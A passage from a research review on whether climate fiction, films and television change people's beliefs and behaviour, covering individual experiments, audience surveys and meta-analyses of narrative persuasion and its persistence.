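| Clicked through to a site for emailing Congress | 14.5% | No detectable change |

The percentages in brackets make the effects sound larger than they are. The story led about four more people in every hundred to click on the map, which is a 54% rise because few people clicked on it otherwise. In standard deviations, the effect is about 0.16 for clicks and about 0.1 for the share of people who donated. Clicking on a map also takes much less commitment than attending a march.

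Interest in emailing representatives often didn't lead to action. In the control group, 43% said they were interested, but when they had the chance a page or two later, only 13% wrote something and 14.5% clicked on the link for sending a message. The story did not significantly raise any of these figures. Page and colleagues can rule out an increase of more than 2.3 percentage points in clicks on that link, but not a smaller one.

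*The Inflation Reduction Act and Stories for Political Advocacy* (2022), the trial's public registration, listed three main outcomes: efficacy beliefs, donations and letters to Congress. The story changed the first two. The researchers added the map of marches halfway through, after the first results had shown a change in beliefs but no clear change in action. They reasoned that people might copy what Annie does, and she never writes to Congress. They disclosed the change before collecting more data, but the finding about marches still deserves less weight than one planned from the start.

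Similar caution applies to the donation result. In the first half of the sample, the story raised the share of people who donated by 1.3 percentage points, which was not significant. In the second half, the increase was 9.5 points.

### The disguised follow-up

People who have just watched a film about a successful march can guess what answer researchers want when asked whether marches work. Page and colleagues dealt with this by asking again one to four days later, in a survey that participants did not know was part of the same study.

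The follow-up appeared on Prolific under a different researcher's name, with a different font and colour scheme, and was presented as a survey about political activity in general. Participants received no invitation and saw it among the other surveys open to them. It took two minutes, and every question that touched on climate change also covered other issues, such as gun control. Of those who had finished the first survey, 85% completed the follow-up, and none gave any sign of connecting the two.

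The story group still believed more strongly in citizen action, by 0.20 standard deviations. The questions were different, so the effect may not have shrunk from 0.51. Some of the effect may have faded, and some of the original 0.51 may have come from people trying to please the researchers. But an effect of 0.20 on people who did not know they were being tested is good evidence that the story changed their beliefs, at least for a few days.

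The effect on donations also remained. Participants could now divide a possible $100 prize between themselves and four lobby groups. The story group promised $1.41 more to the environmental lobby group than the information group did, a rise of about 16% on the control average of $8.55. More surprisingly, the story group also promised 62 cents more to the Heritage Foundation, which campaigns for free-market policies. Perhaps people who had come to believe that advocacy works were more willing to fund all kinds of it, or perhaps the story made them more generous.

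A later version of the study became a chapter of Page's 2024 doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Essays on the Economics of Climate Action*. The thesis abstract reports the same pattern of results. The researchers listed no published paper when they last updated the trial's registration in January 2025.

### Was it the story, the message or the attention?

Page and colleagues compare the story with information about the law. This comparison does not show that fiction persuades better than fact, because the two videos made different claims. The information video explained what the law would do, while the story suggested that ordinary people had brought it about. A true account of a real march, animated by the same studio, might have changed beliefs just as much. The study did not include a group that saw such a video, and Page and colleagues say they cannot separate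 the effect of the plot from that of the music and pictures.

Attention may account for some of the donations. In the first half of the experiment, Page and colleagues asked some people who did not see the story to spend the same five minutes writing answers to questions about childhood pets, when they had first learned about climate change, whether they had noticed its effects, and whether activism was useless. In that half of the sample, answering the questions raised donations by $2.32, and the story raised them by $2.00.

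So a few minutes of thinking about climate change increased donations about as much as Annie's march did. But the questions raised belief in the government's responsiveness by only 0.09 standard deviations, so attention alone can't explain the story's much larger effect on beliefs. For the second half, Page and colleagues replaced the questions with a science quiz, which had no significant effect on donations.

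The story made people feel more motivated (by 0.6 standard deviations) and more hopeful, but also sadder and angrier. Adjusting for efficacy beliefs and feelings of motivation reduced the story's estimated effect on the first round of donations from $2.88 to $1.70. This fits with the story working partly through those beliefs and feelings, although, as in the earlier mediation analyses, the study did not randomise either.

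### Why the results differ

| Study | Audience | Climate story | Compared with | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabherwal and Shreedhar | 903 British adults | Text: George helps the environment | Unrelated story | No change in donations detected |
| Shreedhar and colleagues | 1,085 British adults | The same, as text, audio or animation | Unrelated story, facts | Donations higher after the animation |
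| Morris and colleagues, first study | 158 people in Denmark | Text: reducing waste | Neutral article, same content as information | Donations too imprecise to judge |
| Wong-Parodi and Feygina | 438 Americans | Text: a warming North Pole | Scientific information | No difference in donations or sign-ups |
| Page and colleagues | 5,879 Americans, mostly worried | Animation: a march leads to a law | Information about the law | Donations and clicks on a march map higher, emails unchanged |

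One difference is the medium. Both stories that clearly raised donations were animations of about five minutes, and none of the written stories did so reliably. But video is not enough by itself. Page and colleagues' informational video about the law had no effect on donations, and Morris and colleagues' story videos did not lead people to give more time or money.

The stories also taught different lessons. George's story shows that a decent person can eat a vegan lunch, but not that doing so makes a difference. Annie's march ends in a law, so her story supplies what the Extended Parallel Process Model calls response efficacy, the belief that an action will work. Non-fiction with a similar message has worked too. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues tested 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy on 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*. The most consistently effective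 one stressed what people can achieve together and how good it feels to take part, and it raised advocacy by up to 10 percentage points. The message may therefore matter more than whether it comes as fiction.

The World Economic Forum (2026) argues that moving climate stories from fear to agency can lead to more ambitious policies. Page and colleagues' results support the first step of that argument, since a story about agency changed beliefs and some behaviour. However, they did not compare it with a frightening story, and the outcome closest to policy, emails to Congress, was the one that did not change.

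The effect of 0.51 is the largest here on any belief about climate politics, but it comes from questions very close to the plot. The story shows a government giving way to citizens, and participants then answered questions about whether governments do so. The effect looked much smaller when Page and colleagues asked for numbers instead. Participants estimated how likely Congress would be to pass a climate bill if 2% of Americans contacted their representatives, and then if 10% did. In the control group, the extra support raised the estimated chance by 9.0 percentage points on average. The story made this increase only 0.9 points larger.

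Annie's story did not clearly raise donations more than George's. Its effect was between 0.1 and 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for the George animation (95% interval 0.05 to 0.43). Some of the apparent disagreement between the studies also comes from their different sample sizes. Page and colleagues had about 2,000 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of 0.1. An experiment with just over 200 in each group, like the two British ones, would miss an effect of that size more than four times in five. The written George story might therefore have raised donations as much as Annie's did without researchers detecting it.

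The audience probably explains much of the rest. Page and colleagues' participants were already worried and wanted the government to do more, but most did not believe that it listened. Many of the Alarmed are in the same position. The story could add little to their worry, which rose by just 0.09 standard deviations, but it had plenty of room to change their view of what citizens can do. The British samples included people who were less convinced that climate change needed a response, and a story about a successful march might have shown them that protest can work without addressing that doubt. Page and colleagues screened out anyone who doubted that climate change is mostly human-caused, so their experiment provides no evidence about how such people would have responded to Annie and Gilbert.

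## Experiments and audience studies with climate films and television

Researchers studied the audience of a climate film fourteen years before Schneider-Mayerson published his first survey of readers. The film, the disaster movie *The Day After Tomorrow*, opened in May 2004 and drew about 10% of the American population, a larger audience than most novels reach. Screen researchers have also followed up with viewers more often, at intervals from a few days to more than three months, whereas the first experiment on climate short stories followed up with readers only once, after a month.

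### *The Day After Tomorrow*

In *The Day After Tomorrow*, fresh water pours into the North Atlantic and shuts down the ocean current that warms it. Within weeks, a tidal wave drowns Manhattan and a new ice age begins. The hero is a climate scientist whose warnings the American vice president ignored. In *Double Impact*, Reusswig, Schwarzkopf and Pohlenz (2004) checked the plot against the science. They judged that warming might conceivably shut down the current, but that the ice age was very improbable or false and the tidal wave was false.

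The director, Roland Emmerich, dealt with the slowness of climate change by speeding it up. Studies of his audiences can therefore test the worry that such a story makes people fear the flood on the screen rather than the process behind it.

Anthony Leiserowitz, one of the researchers behind the Six Americas, surveyed the American public a week before the film opened and again about three weeks after. According to the abstract of his *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), both samples were nationally representative, and the second included extra people who had seen the film so that he could compare viewers with non-viewers.

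In Britain, *Does tomorrow ever come?* (Lowe, Brown and colleagues, 2006) instead compared the same viewers' answers before and after the film. The researchers approached people in the foyer of a Norwich cinema and asked them nearly the same questions each time. Of the 404 people who began, 301 completed both sets of questions. Reusswig and his colleagues did the same in six German cities. The American figures in the table come from Leiserowitz's later account of his study, *The Day After Tomorrow*.

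| Study | Comparison | Concern | How likely climate change seemed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leiserowitz, United States | Viewers and non-viewers | 83% of viewers concerned, 72% of non-viewers | Over 80% of viewers expected more intense weather, 72% of non-viewers |
| Lowe and colleagues, Britain | 301 viewers, before and after | Rose from 4.20 to 4.39 out of 5 | Expectation of experiencing it personally fell from 5.55 to 5.32 out of 8 |
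| Reusswig and colleagues, Germany | 1,118 viewers, before and after | | Share calling it "very probable" fell from 41.8% to 25.7% |

Concern among the British viewers rose only slightly, by a little over 0.2 standard deviations. About 26% became more concerned, 12% became less concerned and 61% did not change. There was no control group, and viewers who had just watched a film about a climate disaster could guess why they were being asked about the climate. But Lowe and colleagues had mixed the climate question in with others, and concern about radioactive waste and the loss of species also rose significantly, while concern about terrorism, AIDS and poverty did not. The viewers had evidently not just given higher ratings to every issue, though their new concern was about the environment in general as much as the climate.

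The American gap of 11 percentage points looks larger, but self-selection could explain all of it if concerned people were about 1.8 times as likely as others to buy a ticket. Leiserowitz reports that viewers still differed from non-viewers after he adjusted for demographic and political factors, but those adjustments don't account for earlier concern about the climate. In Norwich, only 5% of viewers said they came because they were interested in climate or environmental films, and 74% had liked the trailer. In Germany, 36% gave the climate as a reason for coming.

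Leiserowitz concludes that a film can have social impact "at scale". But even if the film caused the whole gap, an 11-point increase among a tenth of the population would raise national concern by only about 1 point.

Leiserowitz and Philip Solomon Hart also measured behavior by counting visits to six websites about global warming. They found that traffic was higher from ten days before the film's release to nineteen days after. The rise can't all be due to the story, because it began before the public had seen the film. Trailers, interviews and arguments over the science probably sent people to the websites too.

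### Did the disaster make climate change seem more likely?

Beyond the modest rise in concern, the studies disagree about how the film affected viewers' beliefs about climate change. American viewers were more likely than non-viewers to believe that global warming could shut down the Gulf Stream or bring on an ice age. This was close to what Leiserowitz had predicted. In his grant proposal, listed on Grantome, a database of research grants, he expected the film to shift people's idea of climate change from gradual warming to something abrupt and catastrophic. In Britain and Germany, people were less sure that climate change would happen after seeing the film than before.

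The change among German viewers was large. Of the 461 who had called climate change very probable before the film, half (230) called it only "rather probable" two hours later. Few became outright sceptics, and the share who thought climate change improbable rose only from about 9% to 11%.

Reusswig and colleagues had expected the opposite. They suggest, though they admit this is speculative, that viewers expected slow, steady warming, saw an ice age instead, and in many cases concluded that climate change was perhaps less certain than they had thought. Only about 10% of the audience dismissed the film as pure fiction, so the doubt did not come mainly from them. Most believed that the film exaggerated a scientifically sound idea, but they had no way of telling by how much. A participant in one of the Norwich discussion groups complained of not knowing "where the truth ended and Hollywood started".

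Part of the conflict arises because the studies asked different questions. A person who had never heard that warming could cause an ice age might learn of the possibility from the film, and so agree that it *could* happen, while becoming less sure that climate change *would* happen in their own lifetime. The German viewers' belief also had more room to drop, since 91% of them had thought climate change at least rather probable before seeing the film.

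The results on extreme weather are harder to reconcile. The European studies deserve more weight because they found that the same people became less certain within an evening, which self-selection can't explain. Their results also count against a simple version of the simulation heuristic, according to which seeing Manhattan flooded on film should make people think it more likely. Vivid scenes may raise viewers' estimates of an event's likelihood only when the event looks possible.

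Greater concern can evidently go along with greater doubt. Andrew Balmford and colleagues at Cambridge questioned some British filmgoers before the film and others after it. According to Inkstain's *Hollywood and Climate Change* (2004), those who had seen it wanted to spend more on reducing greenhouse gases but were less likely to understand the science correctly. In Norwich, viewers could choose more than one cause for the sudden climate change in the film; 83% chose the fresh water flowing into the Atlantic and only 30% chose greenhouse gases. Most had followed the plot well, but greenhouse gases, the cause people could do something about, had made less impression.

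The share of German viewers who rated their government's climate policy good or very good also rose, from 19% to 28%, although German policy plays no part in the film. Emmerich probably didn't intend this effect. Reusswig and colleagues suspect that viewers thought better of their government's policy after seeing the film's obstinate American politicians.

About four weeks later, they telephoned some of the viewers again. Among the 99 people who answered the question all three times, the number in the most certain category fell from 48 before the film to 30 just after it, then rose to 33 in the follow-up. These were volunteers, and four weeks of news had come in between, but most of the doubt seems to have lasted.

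The motivation to act may not have lasted as long. Straight after the film, 44% of the Norwich viewers said they would try to do more, but fewer than 3% planned to join an environmental group or lobby the government. A month later, Lowe and colleagues held discussions with eleven of the viewers and found that their sense of urgency had faded. One had begun to recycle more. Another had wanted to do something but did not know what, and a third pointed out that the film ended without telling viewers what they could do. Eleven people are too few to show how common these reactions were.

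### *The Age of Stupid* after ten weeks

None of the researchers who studied *The Day After Tomorrow* checked whether viewers had acted on climate change. In *Lights, camera … action?*, Howell (2011) checked this for *The Age of Stupid*, a 2009 British film that mixes fiction with documentary. Pete Postlethwaite plays an old man in the ruined world of 2055 who looks through footage from 2008 and asks why people did not save themselves. The footage is real and follows people including a French mountain guide who works among retreating glaciers and the founder of an Indian budget airline. Any effect of the film may therefore come from these facts as much as from the fictional story around them.

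Howell questioned 241 people at an Edinburgh cinema before and after the film, and 162 of them again ten to fourteen weeks later. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each of four statements.

| Statement | Before | Just after | 10–14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| I feel motivated to do something about climate change | 90.2 | 95.8 | 91.4 |
| I can do something to prevent it getting worse | 85.7 | 93.6 | 87.8 |
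| I do as much as I can about it | 64.5 | 52.8 | 57.7 |
| It's worth lobbying politicians about it | 89.0 | 90.7 | 82.8 |

The increases in motivation and in the efficacy belief had disappeared by the follow-up. People were also less convinced that lobbying was worthwhile than they had been before seeing the film. Howell suggests this was because newspapers had meanwhile exposed Members of Parliament for abusing their expenses. Without a control group, researchers cannot separate the film's lasting effect from the effects of other events that spring.

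The numbers in the first column are high because the film attracted people who already cared about climate change. Before it started, 81.7% were "very concerned", and 62% had given money in the past year to a group that campaigned on the issue. Viewers already at the top of the scale could not score higher, so Howell also asked them directly whether the film had increased their concern. More than half replied "a lot", yet the share who were very concerned rose only to 83.3%. The limit of the scale may partly explain this gap, but viewers who sympathised with the film may also have overstated its effect. The same doubt applies to the Norman Lear Center's *Climate Change & Storytelling*, which reports that viewers of the Apple TV+ drama *Extrapolations* felt it had shaped their knowledge and attitudes.

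A frightening film without instructions did not make this audience feel helpless on average, though about 15% were more confused about what they could do. The Extended Parallel Process Model would predict this for people who already believed they could act, and 92% said before the film that they knew how to reduce their emissions. About 71% also thought devastation like that in the film was likely by 2055, whereas Norwich viewers of *The Day After Tomorrow* rated the likelihood of its sudden climate change near the middle of the scale. The documentary footage may explain this difference, or the audiences may have differed already.

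At the follow-up, about 60% of the respondents said they had done at least one thing because of the film. Most strikingly, 22% said they had decided to cut down or give up holiday flights in the long term, which matters far more than the recycling and shopping bags reported in other studies. Another result was that 12% had written to a politician because of the film. Howell notes that it is easier to state an intention not to fly than to keep it, and that some people may have been saving money in the recession. Still, an action can outlast the feeling that prompted it, since someone who booked a train in April can take it in June even if they are less motivated by then.

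Among viewers of *The Age of Stupid*, those who had done the least about climate change beforehand reported the most new actions. Nine in ten of those already doing a great deal attributed no further action to the film. If it had drawn the audience of *The Day After Tomorrow*, it might have prompted more new action, or those viewers might have dismissed it.

### *Don't Look Up* and whether a story must name its subject

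In *Don't Look Up*, a Netflix satire released in December 2021, two astronomers discover that a comet is about to hit the Earth and cannot get politicians or television hosts to take it seriously. The comet stands for climate change, so the film is an allegory rather than climate fiction in the strict sense.

Merry and Payne surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,045 Americans a few months later. Viewers who were deeply engaged with the film held stronger pro-environmental attitudes, among both Republicans and Democrats. Like most findings about transportation, this is only a correlation, and people who already thought that leaders ignore climate scientists may well have found the film more engaging for that reason.

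The environmental nonprofit Rare tested pairing *Don't Look Up* with a video about the climate featuring the film's star, Leonardo DiCaprio. According to the Los Angeles Times' *America is moving backward on climate. Here's how Hollywood can help* (2025), people who watched both were far more likely to support climate action than people who watched only the film. Viewers may not connect an allegory to its real subject unless somebody points it out. But the video might have worked just as well without the film, and only a group that watched the video alone could rule that out.

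### *Madam Secretary* and the week afterwards

Scripted television and films rarely mention climate change. The Norman Lear Center (2022) searched the scripts of 37,453 television episodes and films from 2016 to 2020 and found a climate-related keyword in 2.8% of them. *Madam Secretary*, a CBS drama about an American secretary of state, had the most mentions of any broadcast series.

Researchers chose one of its episodes for the most carefully timed experiment on climate fiction so far. In the episode, a "super typhoon" threatens to destroy the Pacific island nation of Nauru, and the secretary of state, Elizabeth McCord, has to evacuate and resettle everyone who lives there. *Climate Fiction, Real Impact*, a preprint, describes a randomised controlled trial with 1,014 people. The researchers measured beliefs and attitudes four times:

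- before the episode
- immediately after it
- three to five days later
- seven to ten days later

The questions covered belief in climate change, support for government action, what people thought others expected of them, and other things that might lead a person to act. Watching the episode significantly increased pro-climate beliefs and attitudes. The increases tended to shrink over the following days, but many remained at the last measurement.

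In *Small Screen, Big Impact*, Tiwathia, Thulin and colleagues report that viewers worried more about climate change, were more certain that it threatens society, and gave more support to government action. Several attitudes on climate justice that the researchers describe as hard to change also improved. The climate justice result fits the plot of the *Madam Secretary* episode, in which a powerful country has to decide what it owes to a small one. The episode treats the people who lose their homes as the heroine's responsibility rather than a threat to her, whereas *The Water Knife* left some readers afraid of climate migrants.

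This is the best evidence so far that a climate story on screen can change attitudes for longer than an evening. But neither the abstract nor the summary includes an effect size or a list of which changes lasted. If the researchers split 1,014 people into two equal groups, a difference of about 0.12 standard deviations would be statistically significant, and a smaller one could be if they adjusted for people's first answers. "Often" is also vague, which matters because in a study with many outcomes, a few can stay significant by chance.

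Repeating the questions can also bias the answers, because a viewer who reported more worry on the night of the episode may give a similar answer a week later to be consistent. Page and colleagues avoided this by disguising their follow-up as an unrelated survey, but this study's abstract mentions no such precaution.

Neither text names a funder. The four people who wrote the summary worked for Rare, which has an interest in the result. Rare runs a Climate Culture Entertainment Lab, which believes, according to Public News Service (2023), that scriptwriters may want more climate content but lack the time for research. The summary also slightly overstates how long the changes were shown to last. It says they persisted "even two weeks" after viewing, but the last measurement came at seven to ten days. Other researchers should repeat the trial, though none of this makes it wrong.

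Rare has since run a larger experiment with 3,600 people. Some watched a television episode about extreme heat, and others watched an unrelated episode. Anirudh Tiwathia told the Los Angeles Times in June 2025 that viewers of the heat episode were more concerned and better informed afterward. At that time, Rare was still testing whether these effects lasted several weeks.

### From the screen to the page

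The *Madam Secretary* trial fills part of the month-long gap between measurements in the experiment on climate short stories. If written stories behave similarly, their effects probably fade over days and weeks rather than overnight. Schneider-Mayerson argues that repetition makes the effects last. A television series could test this better than a novel because it can return to the subject every few weeks.

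Television can also reach people who aren't looking for a climate story, which novelists mostly can't do. People who follow *Madam Secretary* for its politics will see the typhoon even if they would never pick up a climate novel. *Climate report*, a British study of climate content on screen, found that viewers became more concerned both when climate was central to a programme and when it came up only in passing. This gives some support to Winkler and Appel's wish for novels in which climate change is not the main subject, though nobody has made the same comparison with novels.

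Other differences could favour either medium. A film supplies pictures that readers would have to imagine. In *Cli-fi videos can increase charitable donations*, only the animated version of a story raised donations, so a printed version of *Madam Secretary* might not have done as well. Regular viewers of a series have also known its characters for years, whereas a short story has to introduce its own within a few pages. But people spend many hours reading a novel, and it can explain how an ocean current shuts down or why a government fails to act.

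The reaction to the speed of *The Day After Tomorrow* may carry over to novels more easily, because viewers were reacting to the plot and not to the special effects. A novelist who compresses a century of warming into one winter could likewise leave readers more concerned but less convinced. Readers who do believe the story may form false expectations, like the reader of *The Ice People* who thought the oceans were warming by a degree a year.

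## How large story effects are and how long they last, across many studies

Most experiments on climate fiction have tested one or two stories, and many were too small to measure a modest effect precisely. A meta-analysis gives a more precise estimate by averaging the results of many studies, with more weight on the most precise ones. There are too few experiments on climate fiction for a meta-analysis, but we can estimate the genre's likely effect from larger bodies of research on stories about any subject and on climate messages of any kind. *Charting the Empirical Terrain of Narrative Persuasion* (Sun, Li and Wang, 2025) covers 17 meta-analyses of stories and persuasion published between 1997 and 2023.

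### Stories on any subject

Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives on beliefs, attitudes, intentions*, pooled studies of whether people who receive a story move towards its point of view. They reported correlations (*r*) between receiving a story and giving answers that agree with it. For two groups of equal size, the conversion to the effect size *d* is:

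*d* = 2*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

For beliefs, *r* was 0.17, so *d* is 0.34 ÷ 0.985, or about 0.35.

| Outcome | Results pooled | Participants | *r* | *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 37 | 7,376 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 7,132 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| Intentions | 28 | 5,211 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Behaviour | 5 | 978 | 0.23 | 0.47 |

These effects are between small and medium. The estimated effect on behaviour is the largest, but it comes from only five results, so it is weak evidence that stories change what people do more than what they think.

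A newer meta-analysis, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), found a smaller average effect of 0.24 (95% interval 0.14 to 0.33). It pooled 63 experimental comparisons between people who received a story and people who received nothing or something unrelated. The stories were films, television programmes, radio dramas and podcasts, on subjects from vaccination to prejudice against migrants. The average effect was 0.32 for beliefs, 0.28 for attitudes, 0.30 for intentions and 0.21 for behaviour. Stories made purely to entertain had about the same effect as those made to teach something (0.24 and 0.23).

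One of Rahmani and colleagues' coding rules may have inflated the average a little. When neither a study's researchers nor their theory predicted which way a story would push people, Rahmani's team recorded the size of the effect and ignored its direction, so a chance result in either direction counted as persuasion.

They also left out printed stories, which matters for novels, and other meta-analyses disagree about whether stories persuade less in print. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) pooled 25 studies and found that audio and video stories had a significant effect but printed ones did not. Braddock and Dillard found that the medium made no difference.

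### What a climate message usually achieves

Climate messages have much smaller effects than these. Rode, Dent and colleagues (2021), in *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States*, pooled experiments that compared Americans who received a climate message with a control group. The messages included scientific consensus, economic benefits, religious appeals and attempts to make climate change feel close. Across 69 samples, messages meant to increase belief or concern had an average effect of 0.08. If answers follow a bell curve, about 53% of people who received a message would score above the control group's median, compared with 50% if the messages had no effect.

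| Attitude | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Climate change is happening | 0.12 |
| Climate change is a risk | 0.11 |
| Humans are causing it | 0.10 |
| Concern or worry | 0.08 |
| Support for climate policy | 0.01 |

Messages had less effect on policy support than on any of the other attitudes. Rode and colleagues suggest this may be because policies cost money, or because many of the messages were about the science and contained little about policy.

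Some climate stories have done well compared with these averages. The effects in the first experiment on climate short stories were probably at least 0.2, although its participants came from the two groups most likely to respond. In the two British experiments combined, the written story about George raised policy support by about 0.14, well above the average of 0.01. The story about Annie's march raised worry by 0.09, which is close to the average for concern, but it raised belief in the government's responsiveness by 0.51. Rode and colleagues' categories don't include that belief, and fewer people had probably made up their minds about it.

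Climate stories may also have smaller effects than stories on other subjects because most people have already heard a lot about climate change and formed settled opinions. Rode and colleagues found almost the same effect among conservatives (0.07), moderates (0.09) and liberals (0.09), so the low average doesn't seem to come from conservatives rejecting climate messages.

*A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues) tested the ten most-cited strategies on 13,544 Americans and found similarly modest effects. Six of the ten changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none increased donations to environmental causes.

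It may be easier to make people doubt climate change than to persuade them of it. Rode and colleagues also pooled 14 studies of messages disputing climate change and found that the messages lowered belief and concern by 0.29.

### Stories against facts

Stories have a small or uncertain advantage over the same content presented without a story. Shen and colleagues found an average effect of *r* = 0.063 for health stories, or a *d* of about 0.13. Rahmani and colleagues found an average advantage of 0.23 across 14 comparisons, but the interval runs from −0.13 to 0.60, so the true difference could be zero. They suggest that the main strength of stories may be that they attract a larger audience, which their experiments could not test because everyone had to watch or listen.

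Two meta-analyses suggest that stories and statistics affect different outcomes. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence on beliefs, attitude*, found that statistics influenced beliefs and attitudes more than stories did, while stories had more influence on intentions. In environmental communication, Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, found that stories raised both intentions and perceived risk. The effect of statistics on attitudes varied more with circumstances and was stronger when the figures were local.

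Mario Herberz and Tobias Brosch of the University of Geneva compared 15 strategies for promoting climate action across 71 studies with 216,000 participants. Emotional storytelling, images and a sense of wonder at nature did significantly better than scientific evidence alone. The subheading "Fiction beats facts" in Swissinfo's *Emotions beat facts at promoting climate action, says study* overstates this finding, because an emotional story can be true.

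In the British experiment, a text adapted from an IPCC report raised policy support more than George's story did, which seems to conflict with the Geneva result. The IPCC text also made people much sadder and guiltier than the story did, so both results could mean that the more emotional message has the larger effect, whether or not it is fiction.

### How far to trust the averages

The average effect across published studies can be too high if journals reject studies that find no effect. A small study usually reaches statistical significance only if the effect it finds is large. So if small studies that found little go unpublished, the small studies in a meta-analysis will show larger effects than the big studies.

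Rahmani and colleagues found almost no relationship between a study's size and its effect across their 377 findings, and Rode and colleagues found no sign of one either. Rode's team also reduced the problem of missing results by writing to researchers. Only 15 of the 75 qualifying reports contained all the numbers the team needed, and researchers supplied the missing numbers for another 48.

These tests cannot rule out every kind of bias. A researcher who measures ten outcomes and reports only the three that changed can inflate the average, whatever the size of the study. Voelkel and colleagues' experiment is better protected because it was a registered report, meaning the journal agreed to publish it before anyone knew the results.

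A novelist also can't assume that a particular book will have the average effect of 0.24 or 0.35, because effects vary between studies. Rode and colleagues' prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a new, similar study would probably fall, runs from −0.04 to 0.19. A new climate message might therefore have no effect or a small one, but a medium effect would be surprising. Braddock and Dillard found signs that the effects of stories varied for reasons they could not identify.

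### Does the effect last?

*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) is the most detailed meta-analysis of how long story effects last. It included experiments that gave people either one story or one message without a story, such as a brochure, and measured the effects both immediately and later. Only 14 studies qualified, 12 of them about health. The follow-ups came 1 to 180 days afterwards, with an average of 62 days. The table shows how much more effective the stories were than the other messages.

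| Outcome | Immediately | Later |
|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Beliefs | 0.02 (not significant) | 0.11 (not significant) |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | Not measured | 0.15 |
| All outcomes, fiction only | 0.07 (not significant) | 0.08 (not significant) |

Oschatz and Marker conclude that the greater persuasive power of stories persists for up to six months. But a lasting advantage over another message is not the same as a lasting effect, as these invented numbers show:

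| | Immediately | Two months later |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the story, compared with no message | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Effect of the brochure, compared with no message | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| Story's advantage over the brochure | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Here the story has lost more than half of its effect, but its advantage over the brochure is slightly larger than before. The advantage does show that some effect remains, because the difference would be zero if both the story and the brochure had stopped working.

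Oschatz and Marker's own results also suggest that the stories' advantage fades. They tested whether it was smaller in studies with longer delays and found a coefficient of −0.002 per day of delay. They describe this as close to zero, but over two months it adds up to a loss of 0.12, which is most of the average advantage of 0.16. The coefficient is rounded and comes from few studies, so it is a poor guide to how fast the advantage fades. But it is statistically significant, and it doesn't support the idea that the advantage stays constant.

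The last row in the table of results is the most relevant to climate fiction. The seven studies of fiction found an advantage of only about 0.08 both immediately and later, too small to distinguish from zero. True stories did little better, at 0.09 immediately and 0.11 later. Three studies did not specify whether their stories were fiction, which may be why the average for all 14 is higher than the figure for either kind.

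In the studies that measured transportation (absorption in the story), it accounted for only about 0.01 of the stories' immediate advantage, and its contribution to the later advantage was not significant.

Rahmani and colleagues' results are more direct evidence on whether effects last, because their control groups received no relevant message. The average effect was 0.27 when measured immediately and 0.20 (95% interval 0.03 to 0.36) when measured between a week and two years later. The later effect is above zero across the whole interval, so films and broadcasts can have effects that last for weeks or longer.

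The averages of 0.27 and 0.20 come largely from different studies, so the small gap between them does not show that stories lose only a quarter of their effect. Rahmani and colleagues report that when researchers measured the same story's effect both soon after exposure and much later, it declined in almost every case. The *Madam Secretary* trial and the month-long follow-up of climate short stories both fit this pattern.

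### The sleeper effect

One experiment with printed fiction found the opposite. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, gave 81 people either a story that contained true and false claims about the real world or a control story. People who had read the false claims were more likely to believe them, and the effect was larger in a group that answered two weeks later than in one that answered immediately. Readers' certainty about their beliefs fell just after reading but was back to normal two weeks later, which Appel and Richter take as a sign that readers had absorbed the story's claims into their general knowledge.

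Psychologists call a delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect. The term goes back to work by Carl Hovland and colleagues in 1949. The usual explanation is that people at first discount a message from a source they distrust, but later remember the message and forget the source. Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues (1988) distinguish this from a "relative" sleeper effect, in which a message from a trusted source loses its persuasive advantage over one from a distrusted source, but nobody becomes more persuaded over time. Appel and Richter predicted and reported an absolute sleeper effect, meaning that persuasion increased.

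The usual explanation does not fit fiction very well. It requires readers to discount a story at first because it is invented, but Green and Brock found that labelling a story as fiction rather than fact made no consistent difference to its immediate effect. Appel and Richter's idea that the claims merge with general knowledge does not require this initial discounting.

The evidence that stories become more persuasive with time is thin. If Appel and Richter divided their participants equally between two stories and two delays, each group had about 20 people. With groups that small, the 95% interval for the change in the effect between the two measurements extends nearly 0.9 in each direction, so only a very large increase would be distinguishable from chance. *Our House of Cards*, a political science paper on fiction and belief, cites one other study, by Jakob Jensen and colleagues (2011),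 as evidence that the effects of fiction can grow. Oschatz and Marker included Appel and Richter's experiment among their 14 studies and found no significant difference between the average immediate and later effects. None of the follow-ups of climate stories and films described earlier found that the effect grew.

Another difference is that Appel and Richter asked about specific factual claims, while the climate studies mostly asked about worry, attitudes and intentions. Both findings could be right if the feeling a story creates fades but readers keep believing its factual claims. That would be a problem for climate fiction that exaggerates, because readers might keep a false belief long after their concern has faded.

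### Would a whole novel do more?

Schneider-Mayerson thinks the short-story experiment gives a lower limit for the effect of climate fiction. This assumes that the greater length of novels and repeated exposure to the subject both increase the effect, and each assumption needs its own test.

A novel may well have a larger effect than a 20-page story, but the effect can't grow in proportion to the length. If 20 pages had an effect of 0.2 and every further 20 pages added as much, a 400-page novel would have an effect of 4.0, more than ten times the average effect for stories of any kind. So most of the later pages must add very little, and nobody knows whether a novel's total effect would be 0.25 or 0.6.

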